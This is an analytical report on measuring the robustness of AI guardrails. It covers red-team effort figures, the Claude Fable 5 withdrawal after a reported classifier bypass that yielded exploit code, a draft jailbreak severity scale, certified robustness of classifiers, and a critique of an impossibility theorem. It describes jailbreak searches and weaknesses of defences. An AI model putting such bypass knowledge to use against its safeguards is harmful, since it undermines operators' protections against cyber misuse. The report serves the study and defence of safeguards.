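This is quite different from the "discovery time" that red teamers report. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system took its finder 30 hours, but the other 1,700 or so hours of searching found nothing comparable. A defender can use the first number to estimate how quickly a talented or lucky attacker might succeed, and the second to estimate what it would cost to hire enough people to expect a success. UK AISI's six and seven hours are closer to the first, although they depend less on luck because its experts have succeeded against every system.

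Privileged access, by contrast, can make a system look easier to attack than it is. By the end of UK AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, finding a universal attack on biological safeguards meant setting off many flags. If account bans were in force, an ordinary attacker would have to work around them. If a search triggered 400 flags and the operator closed accounts after 20, the attacker would need 20 accounts, and each new one would give the operator another chance to notice a pattern. Anthropic's public challenge also left out part of the operator's response, because the company did not update its classifiers that week, even after attacks succeeded. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory.

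OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. One GPU-hour is an hour's work by a chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search, a figure that counts only the computation of the model under attack. These totals are a better measure of how hard OpenAI searched than of how secure Astra is. The searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. But without knowing how many were found, nobody can work out how much computing time each one took.

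OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59%. Four private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts. Their result would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had published how many hours they worked.

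Once someone has done the work of finding a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. Anthropic allows for this in a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026. The scale scores how easily an attacker could obtain the technique (its discoverability) separately from how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The other two scores cover how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public gets full marks, so a single post online could move the same jailbreak from the lowest discoverability score to the highest.

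Knowing the cost of an attack is of little use to the shop until it compares that cost with what the attacker would gain. A jailbreak that costs £2,000 to develop is a poor way to obtain one customer's address. If the same jailbreak produced unearned refunds of £50 each, it would pay for itself after 40 refunds, and a shop that checked its refunds monthly might not notice until long after that.

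## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a security claim stated partly in terms of the effort an attack would take. In the *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Anthropic said it expected its classifiers against cyber misuse to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic had published much of its test evidence before the dispute began, so the case shows how useful that evidence was.

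### The fallback design

Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of vetted organisations. The public version has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

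At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be up to 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, but a session can contain many requests, and the new classifiers cover far more subjects. Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

If the classifiers catch every cyber request, Fable 5 is no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the classifiers with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. On average the flag came after 27 turns, so Fable 5 had already done some of the work. The test measured the classifiers' coverage but not their resistance to attack, because nobody was trying to evade them.

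### What testers had found before the launch

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber questions; later, some steps of longer attacks |
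| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks, single questions | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The best-known result, more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, came almost entirely from a different model. The public bounty used the same text classifier as Fable 5, but its probe read the activations of Opus 4.8. Participants had no programmatic access for automating attacks and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists these limits. If each submission was an independent attempt, the 2,000 failures against Fable 5 give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, which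 is 50 times higher than the bound from the public bounty.

The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tested jailbreaks on single questions. The partner's thirty known jailbreaks all failed, but UK AISI's experts developed a working one within hours. People who adapt their attacks usually do better than a fixed set of attacks. UK AISI warned that its findings were interim and that the time taken did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. It had not reliably completed long attacks, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

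Anthropic's launch announcement described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said that outside testers had found none "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long tasks in which the model uses tools. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days later, omits that qualification and says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's method for single questions may already have been universal in a narrower sense, if it worked on enough kinds of question.

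### The dispute

The government's order reached Anthropic on the evening of 12 June. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used this power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly. According to Anthropic, the government cited national security in its letter without giving details, and had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass.

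The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, but did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed in a later account. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reported that she rejected the label "jailbreak" and said that defenders need these capabilities.

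The government's concern still has a reasonable basis. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, the unguarded model produced working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If a bypass gives access to a model that strong, the results of one use show only the minimum it can do. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report added nothing to what attackers already had, but not what the same technique would have produced on a harder target.

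Anthropic's own categories are also hard to reconcile with its claim that the behaviour was a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of cyber uses that classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The exploit code seems to belong in that category, however easy it was to produce.

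Anthropic's objection to the remedy is stronger. It argued that a rule of recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all releases by leading AI companies. UK AISI had already found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious than narrow bypasses, in every system covered by its 2025 report, so under that rule the government would have had grounds to recall all of them.

### How both claims can be true

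The statements "no universal jailbreak found" and "a bypass was found" can both be true, because a bypass needs to work on only one forbidden task, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most of them.

Suppose there are 20 forbidden tasks and 20 strategies, each of which unlocks a different task. Each strategy works on only 5% of the tasks, so none is universal. Yet an attacker who knows all 20 can do everything the policy forbids, and an attacker who wants to do one task needs only one strategy. The absence of a universal jailbreak makes misuse harder to scale, because each new task requires another search, but it would do little to protect the shop, where a thief needs only one way to get refunds.

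The word "found" is another limit, because it covers only the strategies that testers tried. The bounty had already produced two narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards were not perfect, so a narrow bypass soon after release was close to what could be expected from the evidence. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how far such a bypass could reach, and the evidence was much less informative about that.

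### The return

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, back into use at selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

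CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no test results or pass mark. If that judgement applied equally to the old safeguards, it does not explain why the model was too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

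### What a 99% block rate leaves unknown

Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of trials behind the 99% figure. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to support that figure with 95% confidence. Even then, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Monitoring may stop the attacker before that, and a request that gets through may still produce nothing useful.

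The 99% figure also covers only one technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. It would still be correct if a reworded version of that technique got through half the time.

Anthropic also does not give the new classifier's false-positive rate. It says only that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, blocking the request does little to prevent the results in Amazon's report. The classifier is mainly useful if the technique could have reached abilities that only Fable 5 has, a possibility Anthropic played down.

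### The draft severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had arisen partly because governments and companies had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft adds up scores on four axes:

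- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work. Output that an expert has to sort through for the few correct results scores lower. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
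- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The total sets a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

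Suppose a consultant finds a way to make a model report flaws in online-shop software that no other available tool can find, and half of the reported flaws are real.

| Axis | Facts of the case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Finds flaws that other tools miss, but an expert must discard the false reports | Medium to high |
| Breadth | Works on three types of flaw | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes a skilled user a day for each shop | Low |
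| Discoverability | Only the consultant and the developer know about it | Zero |

The total would probably put this jailbreak at CJS-1 or CJS-2. If someone published the technique with a script that automated it, the last two scores would rise sharply and could raise the rating to CJS-3, even though the model had not changed. If free scanners could find the same flaws a year later, the capability gain would fall to zero and the rating to CJS-0. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of CJS-4, at the other end of the scale, is a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks.

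The scale would not have settled the June dispute, because someone still has to choose which targets to test and which tools count as the baseline. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0 whatever its other scores, but the rating would be higher if the technique could have found harder flaws. Anthropic also drafted these rules after taking a side in the dispute.

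Such disagreements are common. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic also rejected a separate claim made shortly after the launch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which does such testing. A common severity scale would make these arguments more precise, but outside testers would gain little if the developer still assigned the score.

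Anthropic has since adopted the four axes, unchanged, in its own reporting. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in that model, and still none in Fable 5. This is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak". Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might not count.

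Anthropic has also changed its policy to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June may therefore now be permitted, so anyone comparing the number of bypasses in the two models would first have to check what each was supposed to block.

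## Mathematical proofs about guardrail classifiers

A proof about a guardrail classifier could be much stronger evidence than another thousand hours of red teaming, because it would cover every input in a defined set, not only the attacks testers had tried. Researchers have proved many such results about image recognition but far fewer about guardrails, mainly because nobody knows how to define the right set of inputs.

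### Robustness certificates for images

A digital picture is a list of numbers, so it is easy to calculate how far apart two pictures are. Suppose a network labels a picture x₀ as a stop sign. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture x with

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

For example, the set might contain every picture in which no colour value differs from the original by more than one step out of 255. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the set could contain up to 3^3072 pictures. They all look the same to a person, and no tester could try them all.

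*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how a verifier searches the set for a picture with a different label. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Complete methods always reach an answer, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods calculate upper and lower bounds for the numbers inside the network. They are faster, but the bounds are sometimes too loose to settle the question.

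Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. A verifier that treats y₁ and y₂ as independent computes a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. But the sum is 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. If the label changed only when the sum passed 3, the network would be robust, but this verifier could not prove it. The amount by which the computed range exceeds the true range also tends to grow with each layer.

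Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign", and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then a change of size r cannot reduce that share below

F(F⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where F is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the share stays above 84%, so "stop sign" remains the majority label.

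*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that estimating p takes about 2,000 runs of the network per picture. It presents a method that cuts the certification step to one run, but whose guarantee holds only on average. The paper's main test limited wrong approvals to 5% of pictures. An attacker who can also choose the starting picture could look for one of the wrongly approved pictures.

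Even a full certificate shows only that the label stays the same across the set of pictures it covers. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign may provably make the same mistake on every picture in that set.

### Why text has no equivalent distance

Text has no equivalent of brightness, which can be adjusted by small amounts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that the image methods assume a continuous space, whereas texts consist of separate characters and vary in length. Researchers can count the edits between two texts instead, but that number is a poor guide to meaning. "What is my address?" and "What is her address?" differ by one word, but the shop's assistant should answer only the first. "Where does Mrs Shah live?" shares no words with "What is her address?" but may ask for the same thing.

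*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often paraphrasing a reply changes the verdicts of six guardrail classifiers from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. Among replies that a classifier had confidently called unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies had a paraphrase that changed the verdict. The 36% to 75% range probably rests on few replies, since it includes figures of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. A small language model judged whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some may not have. Still, verdicts changed even though nobody was trying to fool the classifiers, so an attempt to prove that rewording never changes them would almost certainly fail.

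Checking every possible text is infeasible because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains, the number of texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token messages. A verifier therefore needs a set of texts whose structure lets it rule out many at once.

### Guarantees for edited text

Researchers have chosen sets of sentences that they can define exactly, even if those sets only roughly capture which sentences share a meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) certifies that a classifier's label stays the same when an attacker swaps words for synonyms on a fixed list. For a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, that covers 6^20 (about 3.7 quadrillion) sentences, but none with a different word order. *CluCERT* (2025) lets the attacker replace up to a certain number of words with any others.

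In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) also cover inserted and deleted words. For each certificate, their method randomly deletes words from 4,000 copies of a text and takes a majority vote of the classifier's verdicts. They tested it on tasks such as spam detection and film reviews, and acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. A larger certified distance can be a fault in a guardrail, because a classifier that provably gave the same verdict after any one-word change would have to treat "my address" and "her address" alike.

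Erase-and-check, one of two defences from 2023 that offered guarantees against jailbreaks, deletes parts of a prompt, runs a filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if any version is flagged. If an attacker has only added a limited amount of text to a harmful request, one version is the original request, so the defence does at least as well as the filter does on that request alone. Checking many versions also causes more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would block about 19% of harmless prompts if it checked 21 versions of each and its errors were independent.

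SmoothLLM, the other defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and replaces it with a probability estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee is more believable, but it depends on future attacks resembling the known ones. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also uses smoothing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, note that when an attack does not meet a certificate's conditions, the user has only the model's own protection.

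### The size of the networks

Exact methods also struggle with networks as large as modern guardrails. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) summarises the problem as "verified models are not real models". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks that the leading verifiers attempted this year. The sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, and the largest image network has 138 million parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, about 87 times as many as that image network and three million times as many as the sentence classifier.

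Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than their size suggests. The two main vision transformers in a 2025 neural network verification competition have under 80,000 parameters each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that the models' designers made them shallow and narrow because larger ones were too difficult to verify.

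The main obstacle is attention, the step that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. The weights must add up to 1, so uncertainty about one token affects the rest. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact and fast solution for one part of this calculation. In a test on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. On small models trained to distinguish two handwritten digits, it certified 92.5% of cases with 49 tokens at one setting. Length is therefore not the only difficulty, but guardrails often have to process thousands of tokens.

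*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports about 54 seconds per input for a transformer with 265,000 parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but at that scale it verifies only a specially constructed component for closing quotation marks.

The tools may improve quickly. A small team used an AI coding agent for two months to build the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. Better tools would still need an exact property to check.

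### A box around known harmful prompts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka et al., 2026) avoids both problems by verifying only the last layer of a classifier. A transformer first turns the text into a list of numbers, x. Like Anthropic's linear probe, the last layer then multiplies each number x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula.

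The team ran 10,000 known harmful prompts through each classifier and recorded the list x for every prompt. They enclosed these points in a box, with a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i in each dimension. A classifier passes if every point in the box scores above the classifier's threshold, including points that match none of the 10,000 prompts.

A box contains infinitely many points, but only the one with the lowest score matters. Each term w_i x_i depends on a single coordinate, so the verifier can minimise the terms separately. It takes the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where the weight is negative:

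z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

A higher z always gives a higher score, so if this worst point passes, every point in the box passes. The proof is exact, and the calculation takes one small step per dimension.

In a two-dimensional example, w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the first coordinate runs from 0.5 to 1, and the second runs from 0 to 0.8. The smallest value of the first term is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and that of the second is −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. So z_min is 0.2, and the score at the worst point is about 0.55. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.6.

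That failure may not involve any real prompt. Suppose the team had built this box from three prompts at (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.4) and (1, 0.8). Their scores are 0.73, 0.75 and 0.77, so all three pass at the 0.6 threshold. The failing point, (0.5, 0.8), is a corner of the box where there is no prompt. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to follow the spread of the data. These three points lie on a line, so a rotated box could shrink to that line, and its lowest score would be 0.73. The team also tried grouping similar prompts and drawing a smaller box around each group.

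The other method replaces the box with one or more Gaussian clouds fitted to the harmful points. If x follows a Gaussian distribution, so does z, which makes it possible to calculate how much of the cloud scores above the threshold. In the two-dimensional example, a cloud centred on (0.75, 0.4), with independent coordinates whose standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.3, would give z a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.405, and about 92% of the cloud lies above that.

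### What the tests found

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used two thresholds for each. The optimal threshold gave the best balance of errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, and the pessimistic threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same. All three classifiers failed every box test at both thresholds. The table compares the Gaussian results with the ordinary test results, with counts calculated from the published error rates.

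| Classifier and threshold | Share of Gaussian cloud above threshold | Harmful test prompts caught (of 100) | Harmless test prompts blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, optimal (0.37) | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 80% | 100 | 3 |
| BERT, optimal (0.48) | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100% | 100 | 59 |

The coverage figures don't reliably show how well the classifiers work. Llama-3.1-8B did best on real prompts but had less coverage than GPT-2, which did worst. At its optimal threshold, BERT caught 86 of 100 real prompts, although its Gaussian cloud implied it would catch about 55. That gap is too large to be chance, and the cloud probably fits BERT's harmful prompts badly.

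BERT's 100% is a rounded figure for the fitted cloud, and at least one of the 10,000 real prompts scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. BERT reached that coverage only by blocking 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the team had too few prompts to estimate how all the coordinates vary together, so they treated the coordinates within each cloud as independent. This assumption can greatly affect coverage. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two coordinates would raise coverage from 92% to 99.8%. With other weights, correlation could lower coverage.

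### How much the proof covers

The formula is correct, and a box that passed would have a real guarantee, but the failures are less informative. Some of the known harmful prompts scored as low as 0.002 on GPT-2 and 0.003 on Llama-3.1-8B, so a single box around all 10,000 prompts had to fail. Scoring the prompts directly would have revealed the same mistakes, along with the text that caused them. The smaller boxes may have left out the lowest-scoring prompts, because the grouping method can discard outliers, so their failures may come from corners that contain no prompts.

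Llama-3.1-8B represents each prompt with 4,096 numbers, so its box has 2^4096 corners, but there are only 10,000 prompts to fill it. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing point back into text, and nobody knows whether any prompt would produce that point.

A pass would also leave a large gap, because the proof covers only what happens after the transformer has processed the text. Attackers choose the text, and they can look for wording that the transformer places outside the box. Many harmful prompts fall outside it without any disguise. Llama-3.1-8B's single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing. GPT-2's box let in too many harmless prompts. Its precision of 56% implies that at least 44 of 100 harmless prompts fell inside, and the classifier could pass only by blocking them too.

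The results also concern classifiers that the team trained itself in a few hours of computing time. Kezins and colleagues conclude that current guardrails lack deterministic guarantees. This is true, but they did not test Llama Guard or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The same box test could apply to Anthropic's linear probe at a single token.

### Specifying "harmful"

In these tests, "harmful" means "similar to 10,000 examples of toxic text", so the boxes give no information about weapons, privacy or unearned refunds. Even the toxicity labels are debatable. One of the printed misses pairs a string of sexist remarks with a reply about local news articles. That exchange would count as harmful under a policy on what users may write, but might not under one on what the model may say.

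More examples would widen the definition without making it exact. An exact definition would be a rule that sorts every possible text correctly. If a computer could apply that rule quickly, the operator could use it as the guardrail and would not need to verify a classifier. A practical Φ for harm therefore has to describe only part of what people mean by the word. This limit does not prove that useful guarantees are impossible, which would take a different kind of theorem.

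Consistency is one candidate, because researchers can require the same verdict for every rewording without saying what the verdict should be. But a classifier that gives every text the same score is also consistent. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) addresses this with one list of edits that keep the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms, and another of edits that change it, such as adding "not". The aim is for every edit on the first list to move the text's numerical representation less than any edit on the second. A computer can check this exactly because both lists are finite, but someone has to write them, and an attacker can use a rewording that is on neither.

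## Theorems on the limits of guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every prompt written to get past them. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency and lead author of its taxonomy of attacks, wrote the proof. If the proof is correct, no operator could truthfully claim to stop all attacks. Other researchers have proved narrower limits from clearer assumptions.

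### Vassilev's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules covering ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of this result, which concerns the length of computer programs. IEEE Security & Privacy published the article in 2026.

The blocked set, Γ, contains every prompt that the operator's policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to the start of the longest blocked prompt would produce a longer one that also belongs in Γ. A checker, C, takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) equals 1 only if T is true and the checker can verify that p proves it. According to the theorem, every checker has some true statement T for which no proof p makes C(T, p) equal 1.

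Vassilev chooses "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" as T, where x is a prompt in Γ and n is a number of bits. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to contain nearly all of them. The proof has four steps.

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so T is true for infinitely many prompts in it.
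2. A search program goes through longer and longer prompts in Γ and longer and longer proofs, and gives each combination to the checker. If the checker ever accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, the search program outputs x and stops.
3. The search program is short, because only n varies and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the total is about 10,020 bits.
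4. If the search program output a prompt x, then a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000. T would be false for x, yet the checker accepts only true statements. So the search never stops, and the checker never accepts T for any prompt, although T is true for infinitely many.

This is essentially Chaitin's argument, and it works apart from one gap. The search program goes through the prompts in Γ, so it must contain a method that recognises them without error, and such a method would be a perfect filter. The gap is easy to repair by searching through all texts instead, but then the policy plays no part in the argument.

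### From program length to jailbreaks

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system, but this doesn't follow. There seems to be no published criticism or defence of this step yet, so the objections below are based on the proof itself, and Vassilev has not answered them.

The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. Suppose the shop's policy is to block every message that contains the word "postcode". There are infinitely many such messages, and a one-line rule catches them all. Some of them continue with thousands of random letters, and for suitable n no checker can prove T for them. The rule still blocks these messages, even though all of the theorem's conditions hold.

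The proof applies equally to prompts that the policy allows. If there are infinitely many of them, some also need long programs, and no checker can prove that they do. This does not imply that a harmless question about opening hours must sometimes defeat the guardrail.

Vassilev mentions a more relevant statement, that x is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. If the proof had shown that this statement was sometimes true but unprovable, a guardrail that blocked only prompts it could prove harmful would miss some attacks. Even then, a guardrail that blocked everything it could not prove harmless would stop every attack, though it would also refuse some honest customers.

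A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but no prompt evades it. Any theorem that every filter has a bypass must therefore require the filter to let at least one prompt through, and Vassilev's theorem has no such condition.

The conclusion may still be true of the guardrails companies use. UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks is better evidence for it than the theorem. But the theorem has had more general coverage. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated NIST's interpretation without examining the proof.

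### The finite version

Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is huge but finite. Vassilev gives a separate theorem for these models. It covers two cases, one where the programs of n bits or fewer can together output every blocked prompt, and one where they miss some.

In the first case, T is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts T. But under the theorem, there must be a *true* statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker that rejects a false statement is working properly.

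This case is hard to avoid, because a program can always output a prompt by containing it in full. A prompt limited to a million tokens can hold about four million characters, or 32 million bits, so T is false for every possible prompt once n is somewhat above 32 million. The proof needs an n that is larger than the length of the search program but small enough that T is true for some prompt. Such an n may exist if the checker is small. But a large enough checker could store a list of all the true statements of this kind, and the search program, which contains the checker, would then be too long for the proof to work.

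*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for outputs with a maximum length. It proves that a guard with no errors of either kind always exists in this case, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. The paper does not discuss Vassilev's theorem, and its result concerns outputs, but the same reasoning applies to prompts of limited length if the policy is a fixed set of prompts.

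Nobody could write such a list in practice. Vassilev similarly argues that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits. That is a good reason to doubt any claim of complete testing, and it doesn't depend on a theorem from logic. Vassilev also notes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible attacks, but this matters less because a single rule can cover any number of prompts, as the "postcode" rule does.

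### Rice's theorem

Some policies are impossible to enforce perfectly when a model's outputs have no length limit. Amer and colleagues consider a model that can output any finite text. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. This definition includes the usefulness condition that Vassilev's theorem lacks. They prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can correctly sort every text into forbidden and permitted.

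An exact guard is an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard. Every guard for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be corrected with a list of exceptions, which would make the guard exact. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it perfectly.

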